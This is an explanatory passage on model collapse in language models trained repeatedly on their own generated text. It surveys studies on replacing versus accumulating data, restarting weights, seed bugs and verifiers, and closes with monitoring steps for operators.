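The fraction is a random number that averages exactly 1, so the variance might seem safe. But the factors multiply over the rounds, and a 50% rise followed by a 50% fall leaves only 75%. The logarithm of the factor averages about $-1/(n-1)$, so in a typical run the variance shrinks roughly as

$$\sigma_t^2\approx\sigma_0^2\,e^{-t/(n-1)}$$

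With 100 crossing times per round, about 90% of the variance remains after ten rounds, 36% after a hundred and under 1% after five hundred. The mean also drifts, because every sample is slightly off and nothing corrects the error. Eventually, the model generates nearly identical times around a value that may be wrong.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, proved that the variance in this process goes to zero with probability 1. The average variance over many runs doesn't show this, because the variance grows by chance in a few runs and keeps the average up. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues for judging collapse by a single run, because training a large model many times and averaging the results is too expensive.

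### The first demonstration with a language model

Shumailov and colleagues brought the problem to wide attention with a paper in *Nature*. They distinguish early collapse, when a model loses rare content, from late collapse, when its output bears little resemblance to the original data. They name two causes besides the chance losses from finite samples. A model may be unable to represent the data exactly, and training may not find the best weights.

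Their language model was OPT-125m, a small model from Meta with 125 million weights. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles cut into blocks of 64 tokens. The model then wrote the next 64 tokens after every block, producing an artificial dataset as large as the original. The next version trained on that dataset and wrote another, and so on. Real text still served as prompts, but in the main experiment the later training sets contained none of it.

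Fine-tuning on the real articles lowered the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 115 to 34. Later versions, trained on generated text instead, had perplexities 20 to 28 points higher than the first version's, but they had still learned part of the task. When every round kept 10% of the real data, performance fell only slightly. That experiment also made ten passes over the data instead of five, so the real data may not fully explain the smaller drop.

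More of the output was text that the first model would have given a very high probability, and a small part was text that it would never have produced. Given a prompt about medieval church towers, the second version of the model wrote about a St. Peter's Basilica in Buenos Aires.

Shumailov and colleagues generated text with beam search, which probably made the narrowing worse. Beam search looks for the most probable continuation instead of sampling one at random, so it discards unlikely text in every round.

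### Replacing data or adding to it

In the main experiment on Wikipedia, each new dataset replaced the previous one. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested what happens when generated data is added to the existing data instead. They trained small models from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of 470 million tokens of simple children's stories. In each round, the latest model generated a dataset the same size as the original, and they trained a new model either on that dataset alone or on the original stories plus all the text generated so far.

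The table gives the loss on held-out stories, where lower is better. The last column shows a control in which the generated dataset replaced the old one but grew as large as the accumulated data.

| Model and sampling temperature | First model | Fourth, data added | Fourth, data replaced | Fourth, replaced by more data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 million weights, 1.0 | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.18 |
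| 9 million weights, 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | – |
| 126 million weights, 1.0 | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | – |

Adding data instead of replacing it avoided the damage, and the control shows that the larger amount of data was not the only reason. A low temperature, which favours the most probable words, made replacement far more harmful. By the tenth model, the loss was 9.85 at a temperature of 0.3, compared with 2.91 at 1.0.

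Gerstgrasser and colleagues also proved a version of this result for linear regression, in which a model estimates $d$ coefficients from $T$ noisy data points. Each round adds new noise. If the new data replaces the old, all the noise stays in the estimate and the error grows in proportion to the number of models fitted, $n$. If the data accumulates, the noise from round $i$ affects only a share $1/i$ of the data, and its contribution to the squared error is $1/i^2$:

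$$\text{error}=\frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2}\;<\;\frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\cdot\frac{\pi^2}{6}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. The sum never exceeds 1.65, however many rounds follow. The table compares the error with that of the first model.

| Models fitted | Replace | Replace with a growing dataset | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
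| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

Growing the dataset without keeping the original data only slows the rise. *Collapse or Thrive* later confirmed that replacing all the real data leads to collapse, including in language model fine-tuning.

Rare details can still disappear when the average error is bounded. In an experiment by Gerstgrasser and colleagues with generated images of faces, accumulating data preserved the main differences between faces, but glasses and accessories mostly disappeared. The error also kept rising slowly. A rare fact in a manual could also fade if each round adds thousands of question-answer pairs that do not mention it.

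### What counts as collapse

Researchers disagree about collapse partly because they use the word for different things. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) read 28 papers for *Position* and counted eight definitions. Under some, collapse means that the average error on real data rises by any amount, rises disastrously or grows without limit. Under others, it means a change in what the model generates, such as a loss of variety, the disappearance of rare content or the appearance of content that the original data would not support. One definition concerns how much a model gains from more data.

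The same result can count as collapse under one definition but not another. In an earlier experiment with generated images, the error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it counted the rise as collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues took the levelling off as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse.

Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the most alarming forecasts unrealistically assume that developers delete all earlier data after every round. They expect models trained on both real and generated web text to avoid a disastrous rise in average error, but they expect some rare content to disappear. They are not neutral in this dispute, since Schaeffer is also an author of the paper on accumulating data, but their point about definitions still holds.

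They also stress that complete collapse can be slow. In a simple model where each round resamples the previous round's data, the number of rounds before only one outcome is left grows in proportion to the size of the dataset. For data on the scale of the web, they calculate that developers could train trillions of models before noticing the onset. This offers little reassurance to someone with a 500,000-token manual, because the dataset is much smaller and a fact with one expected mention has a 37% chance of disappearing in the first round, long before complete collapse.

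### Three rounds with larger models

Much of this evidence comes from very small models. *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training* (Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) used OLMo-2 models with 7 and 13 billion weights. In each of three rounds, the model generated a billion tokens and then trained on them. In the simplest version, it generated them without a prompt.

| Model and test | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
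|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion, average of six tests | 59.9 | 59.5 | 58.9 | 58.6 |
| 7 billion, Natural Questions | 29.0 | 28.3 | 26.9 | 26.0 |
| 7 billion, HellaSwag | 81.3 | 81.1 | 81.0 | 80.9 |
| 13 billion, average of six tests | 65.3 | 64.5 | 64.2 | 63.6 |
| 13 billion, Natural Questions | 34.5 | 33.7 | 32.9 | 33.0 |
| 13 billion, HellaSwag | 84.8 | 84.1 | 83.9 | 83.3 |

The averages fell gradually, by less than two points. The training settings did not cause the decline, because the 7-billion-parameter model improved when it trained on a billion tokens of real text with the same settings. Using short prompts from real documents did not stop the decline, nor did using larger models. Selecting text by its perplexity, which was tested for only one round, did not stop it either.

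Nakamura and colleagues think that when a model does improve by training on its own text, the credit belongs to the people who designed the prompts, tasks and filters, because these add information the model did not have.

### Facts can fail before fluency

The 7-billion-parameter model lost three points on Natural Questions, which tests factual recall, but only 0.4 on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of a short description. A reader of its output might therefore notice nothing wrong. The 13-billion-parameter model didn't show this gap. It lost 1.5 points on each test, although that was a larger proportional loss on Natural Questions, where its score was lower.

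Le found a similar pattern in predictions of individual words. Le compared a model trained only on real text with OPT-125m trained for ten rounds on a mix of 30% real and 70% generated text. Training on the mix raised the loss by 0.48 per rare word and 0.21 per common word. Names, dates and technical terms are often rare words, so a model trained this way on a manual is likely to lose more accuracy on its facts than on its grammar.

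*SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which models stayed grammatical and confident long after their factual accuracy had begun to fall. The paper's own fine-tuning test found no loss of accuracy from generated text, but it was small and did not involve repeated rounds. The evidence that models lose factual accuracy before fluency is suggestive, and it is strong enough that nobody should judge repeated training on a model's own outputs by how well the text reads.

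An overall factual score can also hide losses in individual skills. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined the separate skills that Llama-3-8B needed for school mathematics problems. Training on accumulated generated data improved the model's strong skills, such as handling data and money, but worsened its weak ones, such as algebra and scheduling.

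### Restarting or carrying the weights forward

Nakamura and colleagues trained each version from the weights of the previous one. The alternative is to start every version from the same original model, so that only the generated text passes from one round to the next. In *SIGMA*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods over 50 rounds, using OPT-125m and 1,000 short passages of software documentation. They used the passages as prompts but never trained on them.

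After each round, they gave the model a fixed list of prompts, and a separate encoder turned every answer into a vector $v_j$ of 384 numbers. They then tracked

$$\log\det G,\qquad G=\sum_j v_j v_j^{\top}$$

which measures how much of the vector space the answers fill. If a model gives nearly the same answer to every prompt, the vectors point the same way and the value drops steeply.

The value fell by 151 when every version restarted from the original model and by 1,537 when the weights carried over. Divided across 384 directions, these drops mean that about 67% of the original spread remained in a typical direction with restarts, and under 2% without them. The loss of spread sped up sharply around round 20.

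Another of Le's experiments shows that restarting isn't always better. Le invented 2,000 people, each living in one of 50 cities, and trained OPT-125m for ten rounds on a mixture of true statements about them and statements generated by the model's previous version. The table gives the share of people whose city the model named correctly, averaged over the last five rounds.

| True statements in each round | Restart from the original model | Carry the weights forward |
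|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 36% |
| 30% | 19% | 65% |
| 50% | 32% | 81% |

With true statements in every round, each version could add to what the previous versions had learned. At 30% and 50%, carrying the weights forward beat training on true statements alone, which gave 55%. But when Le repeated the comparison with abstracts of research papers, the models that carried their weights forward predicted new abstracts worse. Carrying weights forward seems to help a model learn a fixed set of facts that the data keeps repeating, but to weaken its broader knowledge from pretraining. An operator who still has the source text can avoid this trade-off by restarting from the original model and training on everything.

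### A software setting that speeds up collapse

The generation software may explain some reports of very fast collapse. A program that samples text makes its random choices from a starting number called a seed, which researchers often fix so that others can reproduce their results. Liu and Han (2026) found in *Break Step* that fixing the seed can be harmful in vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. If a batch of requests shares one seed, every request gets the same random numbers at each step, so unrelated texts tend to contain the same words in the same places.

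Training makes those words more probable. If the next round uses the same seed, the same random numbers favour them again, and the effect builds up. Liu and Han measured it in StableLM-2-1.6B by the share of four-word sequences that were unique:

| Seed | Before training | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| One seed for all requests, the same every round | 98% | 15% |
| One seed for all requests, new every round | 98% | 95% |
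| A different seed for each request | 99.9% | 99.9% |

Giving every request its own seed fixes this bug, but it removes only the fast loss of variety. With separate seeds, five of the eight models tested still drifted slowly. The other three became incoherent within three rounds, though their variety scores stayed high because incoherent text can be very varied. The bug can't explain the earlier result with OPT-125m and Wikipedia, which used beam search, a method that doesn't depend on random draws.

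### Why returning to the source text is different

In the training loops that collapse, the model's earlier output replaces the original data. Training on questions and answers about a source text can avoid this, because the generator has a chunk of the text in its prompt. A fact that the model has forgotten can therefore still appear in the new training data.

Suppose each round of writing corrupts 3% of the facts. If every round rewrites the previous round's text and nothing repairs an error, the share of correct facts after ten rounds is

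$$0.97^{10}\approx 74\%$$

If every round goes back to the source text, the share is 97% in the tenth round, just as in the first.

Many projects will fall between these extremes. Let $r$ be the share of facts that the generator takes from the source text in each round, chosen at random, while it copies the rest from the last round. The share of correct facts $q$ then follows

$$q_{t+1}=0.97\,\big(r+(1-r)\,q_t\big)$$

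Le uses an equation of the same form. Starting with every fact correct, it gives these results:

| Facts taken from the source in each round | Correct after 10 rounds | Correct in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 0% |
| 10% | 82% | 76% |
| 30% | 91% | 91% |
| All | 97% | 97% |

Even a small share stops the decline, but only a complete return to the source keeps accuracy at 97%.

*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) supports this with a more general theory of networks of models that learn from data sources and from each other. A model can train entirely on generated text without collapsing if the model that wrote the text learns only from stable sources. It collapses if it learns, directly or through other models, from a model with no stable source. An unchanged generator that reads a fixed manual is a stable source, so the student can train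 entirely on its output without collapsing.

"Safely" here means only that errors do not accumulate. The generator may still misread the same sentence or skip the same table in every round, and the text will be no better after ten rounds than after one.

### How the loop closes again

The protection depends on keeping the original text in use, and the simplest way to lose it is to discard that text. An operator might keep only the question-answer pairs to save space, or because a licence for the documents has expired. When the next model needs training data in another style, the generator rewrites the pairs, and later rewrites those rewrites, with no source from which to recover anything the first set missed.

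A trained student can also become the next generator. Because it already knows the subject, it may answer from its weights instead of the chunk, especially if an earlier round taught it something plausible but false. Rewarding it for text that trains models well can narrow its writing further. If the student writes without seeing the source, each round copies the previous one, as in the experiments where models collapsed.

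The hardest case to notice is a model-written note that someone files as a source. Suppose an assistant summarises the ferry notice and mistakes 1911, the year of the first sailing, for the founding year. An employee saves the summary in the company archive. The next time the operator generates pairs, it includes the summary among the source documents, and an answer giving 1911 as the founding year passes a check against the chunk it came from.

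The results of such a process can vary widely between runs. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) studies errors in a store of notes that an AI agent writes to itself, and reports that in one setting all but 3.6% of 220 runs ended at one of two extremes. An average over those runs describes hardly any of them, and one successful trial is weak evidence that the next will succeed.

Le has a theory of how people close the loop. Employees who can ask the model may stop reading the manual, and the documents they write then repeat what the model told them. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 and finding it without the model costs $c$. People switch to whichever option pays better, until asking the model is worth exactly as much as looking the answer up. At that point the model's accuracy is

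$$a^*=1-c$$

If looking something up costs 0.3, the model's accuracy settles at 70%, and people are no better off than without the model. If they can check an answer for 0.05 and look it up only when it is wrong, accuracy settles at about 93%. Le has not tested this with real users and assumes that everyone has the same costs. Still, the result gives operators a reason to put a link to the relevant passage next to every answer.

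Revised documents cause another problem, because old pairs can keep teaching outdated facts. In one version of Le's experiment with invented people, each person had a 40% chance of moving to another city between rounds. When 30% of the statements were up to date, models that carried their weights forward named a former city for 21% of people, and models that restarted did so for 8%. After a revision, the operator should delete the pairs written from the changed passages, even if the rest of the old data stays.

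### What checking can do over many rounds

Filtering single answers removes errors before one round of training. Over many rounds, the filter also decides where the model ends up. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, proved this for linear regression. Their verifier holds a belief $\theta_c$ about the true coefficients $\theta^\star$, and it accepts a generated data point $(x,y)$ only if

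$$|y-x^{\top}\theta_c|\le r\lVert x\rVert+\sigma_c$$

where $r$ sets how strict it is and $\sigma_c$ allows for noise. A new model then trains on the accepted points, and the cycle repeats.

In the long run, the model's estimate converges to the verifier's belief, $\theta_c$, not the true value, $\theta^\star$. A stricter verifier changes only how fast this happens. Suppose a ferry crossing takes 50 minutes and the verifier's belief is 52. A model that starts with an estimate of 60 improves as it moves towards 52, but one that starts at 51 gets worse. Early gains from checking can therefore level off or even reverse.

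Early gains from using a verifier can be large. Yi and colleagues trained an image model on 500 handwritten digits and then retrained it for 40 rounds on its own output. With a verifier, which brought in knowledge that the 500 images did not contain, the digits became clearer and looked comparable to those of a model trained on all 60,000 real images. Without one, quality fell badly and variety disappeared.

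When the questions and answers are about a source text, the theorem is a reason to have the verifier read the original passage each time. Its judgments then stay close to the text, and any bias comes from misreading. But if the verifier also accepts 1911 as the founding year, further rounds will only make the model repeat that mistake more consistently.

A model might instead check its own output without any outside information. *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) shows in theory that filtering by the model's own confidence can prevent collapse, even when all the training data is generated. It also finds that without this filtering, errors grow exponentially unless there is enough real data.

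Experiments with a related filter are less encouraging. Le had OPT-125m keep the half of its generated text that it rated most likely. After ten rounds, 5% of the rare words remained, compared with 57% when it kept a random half. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns error growth under specific conditions, whereas Le measured the loss of rare words. But it is a warning for anyone teaching a model a document, because the facts that most need protection are often the ones the model rates least likely. Filtering by confidence also can't recover a fact the model has forgotten, such as the name of the largest ship.

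In Le's simpler model, reversing the preference so that the filter favoured rare words kept 56% of them instead of 20%. But it also kept the mistakes around them, and the model predicted real text worse than with no filter. A check against the source can avoid this trade-off by accepting rare facts and rejecting rare mistakes.

### Monitoring repeated rounds

An operator who plans several rounds should set up the measurements before the first one:

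1. Keep a protected copy of the source text, and record the origin of every document and pair. Label model-written notes so that the generator never receives them as sources.

2. Have people write a test from the source text, and keep it unchanged and out of the generator's reach. If the questions change between rounds, nobody can tell whether the model or the test has changed. At 80% accuracy, a score on 200 questions has a standard error of nearly three points, so it is better to compare the answers question by question than to react to a small change in the total.

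3. Score rare facts separately. These include facts that appear only once in the source, in a table or in a footnote. Suppose a test has 900 questions on common facts and 100 on rare ones. If accuracy on the common facts rises from 90% to 92% and accuracy on the rare facts falls from 70% to 52%, the overall score is exactly 88% both times.

4. Measure diversity in every round with the same prompts, temperature and length limit, as Gu and colleagues did. Count unique four-word sequences, and use a fixed encoder to measure how much the answers differ in meaning. Give each request its own seed. Someone should also read a random sample, because the models that became incoherent for Liu and Han still had high diversity scores.

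5. Check which facts in the source have at least one correct pair in the new training set. This can reveal a missing fact before training starts, when replacing it costs one more question.

6. Save the weights and data from every round. If the rare-fact score or the diversity falls in two successive rounds, stop, go back to the original model and generate new pairs from the source text. More rounds on the latest output would only train the model further on what is left.
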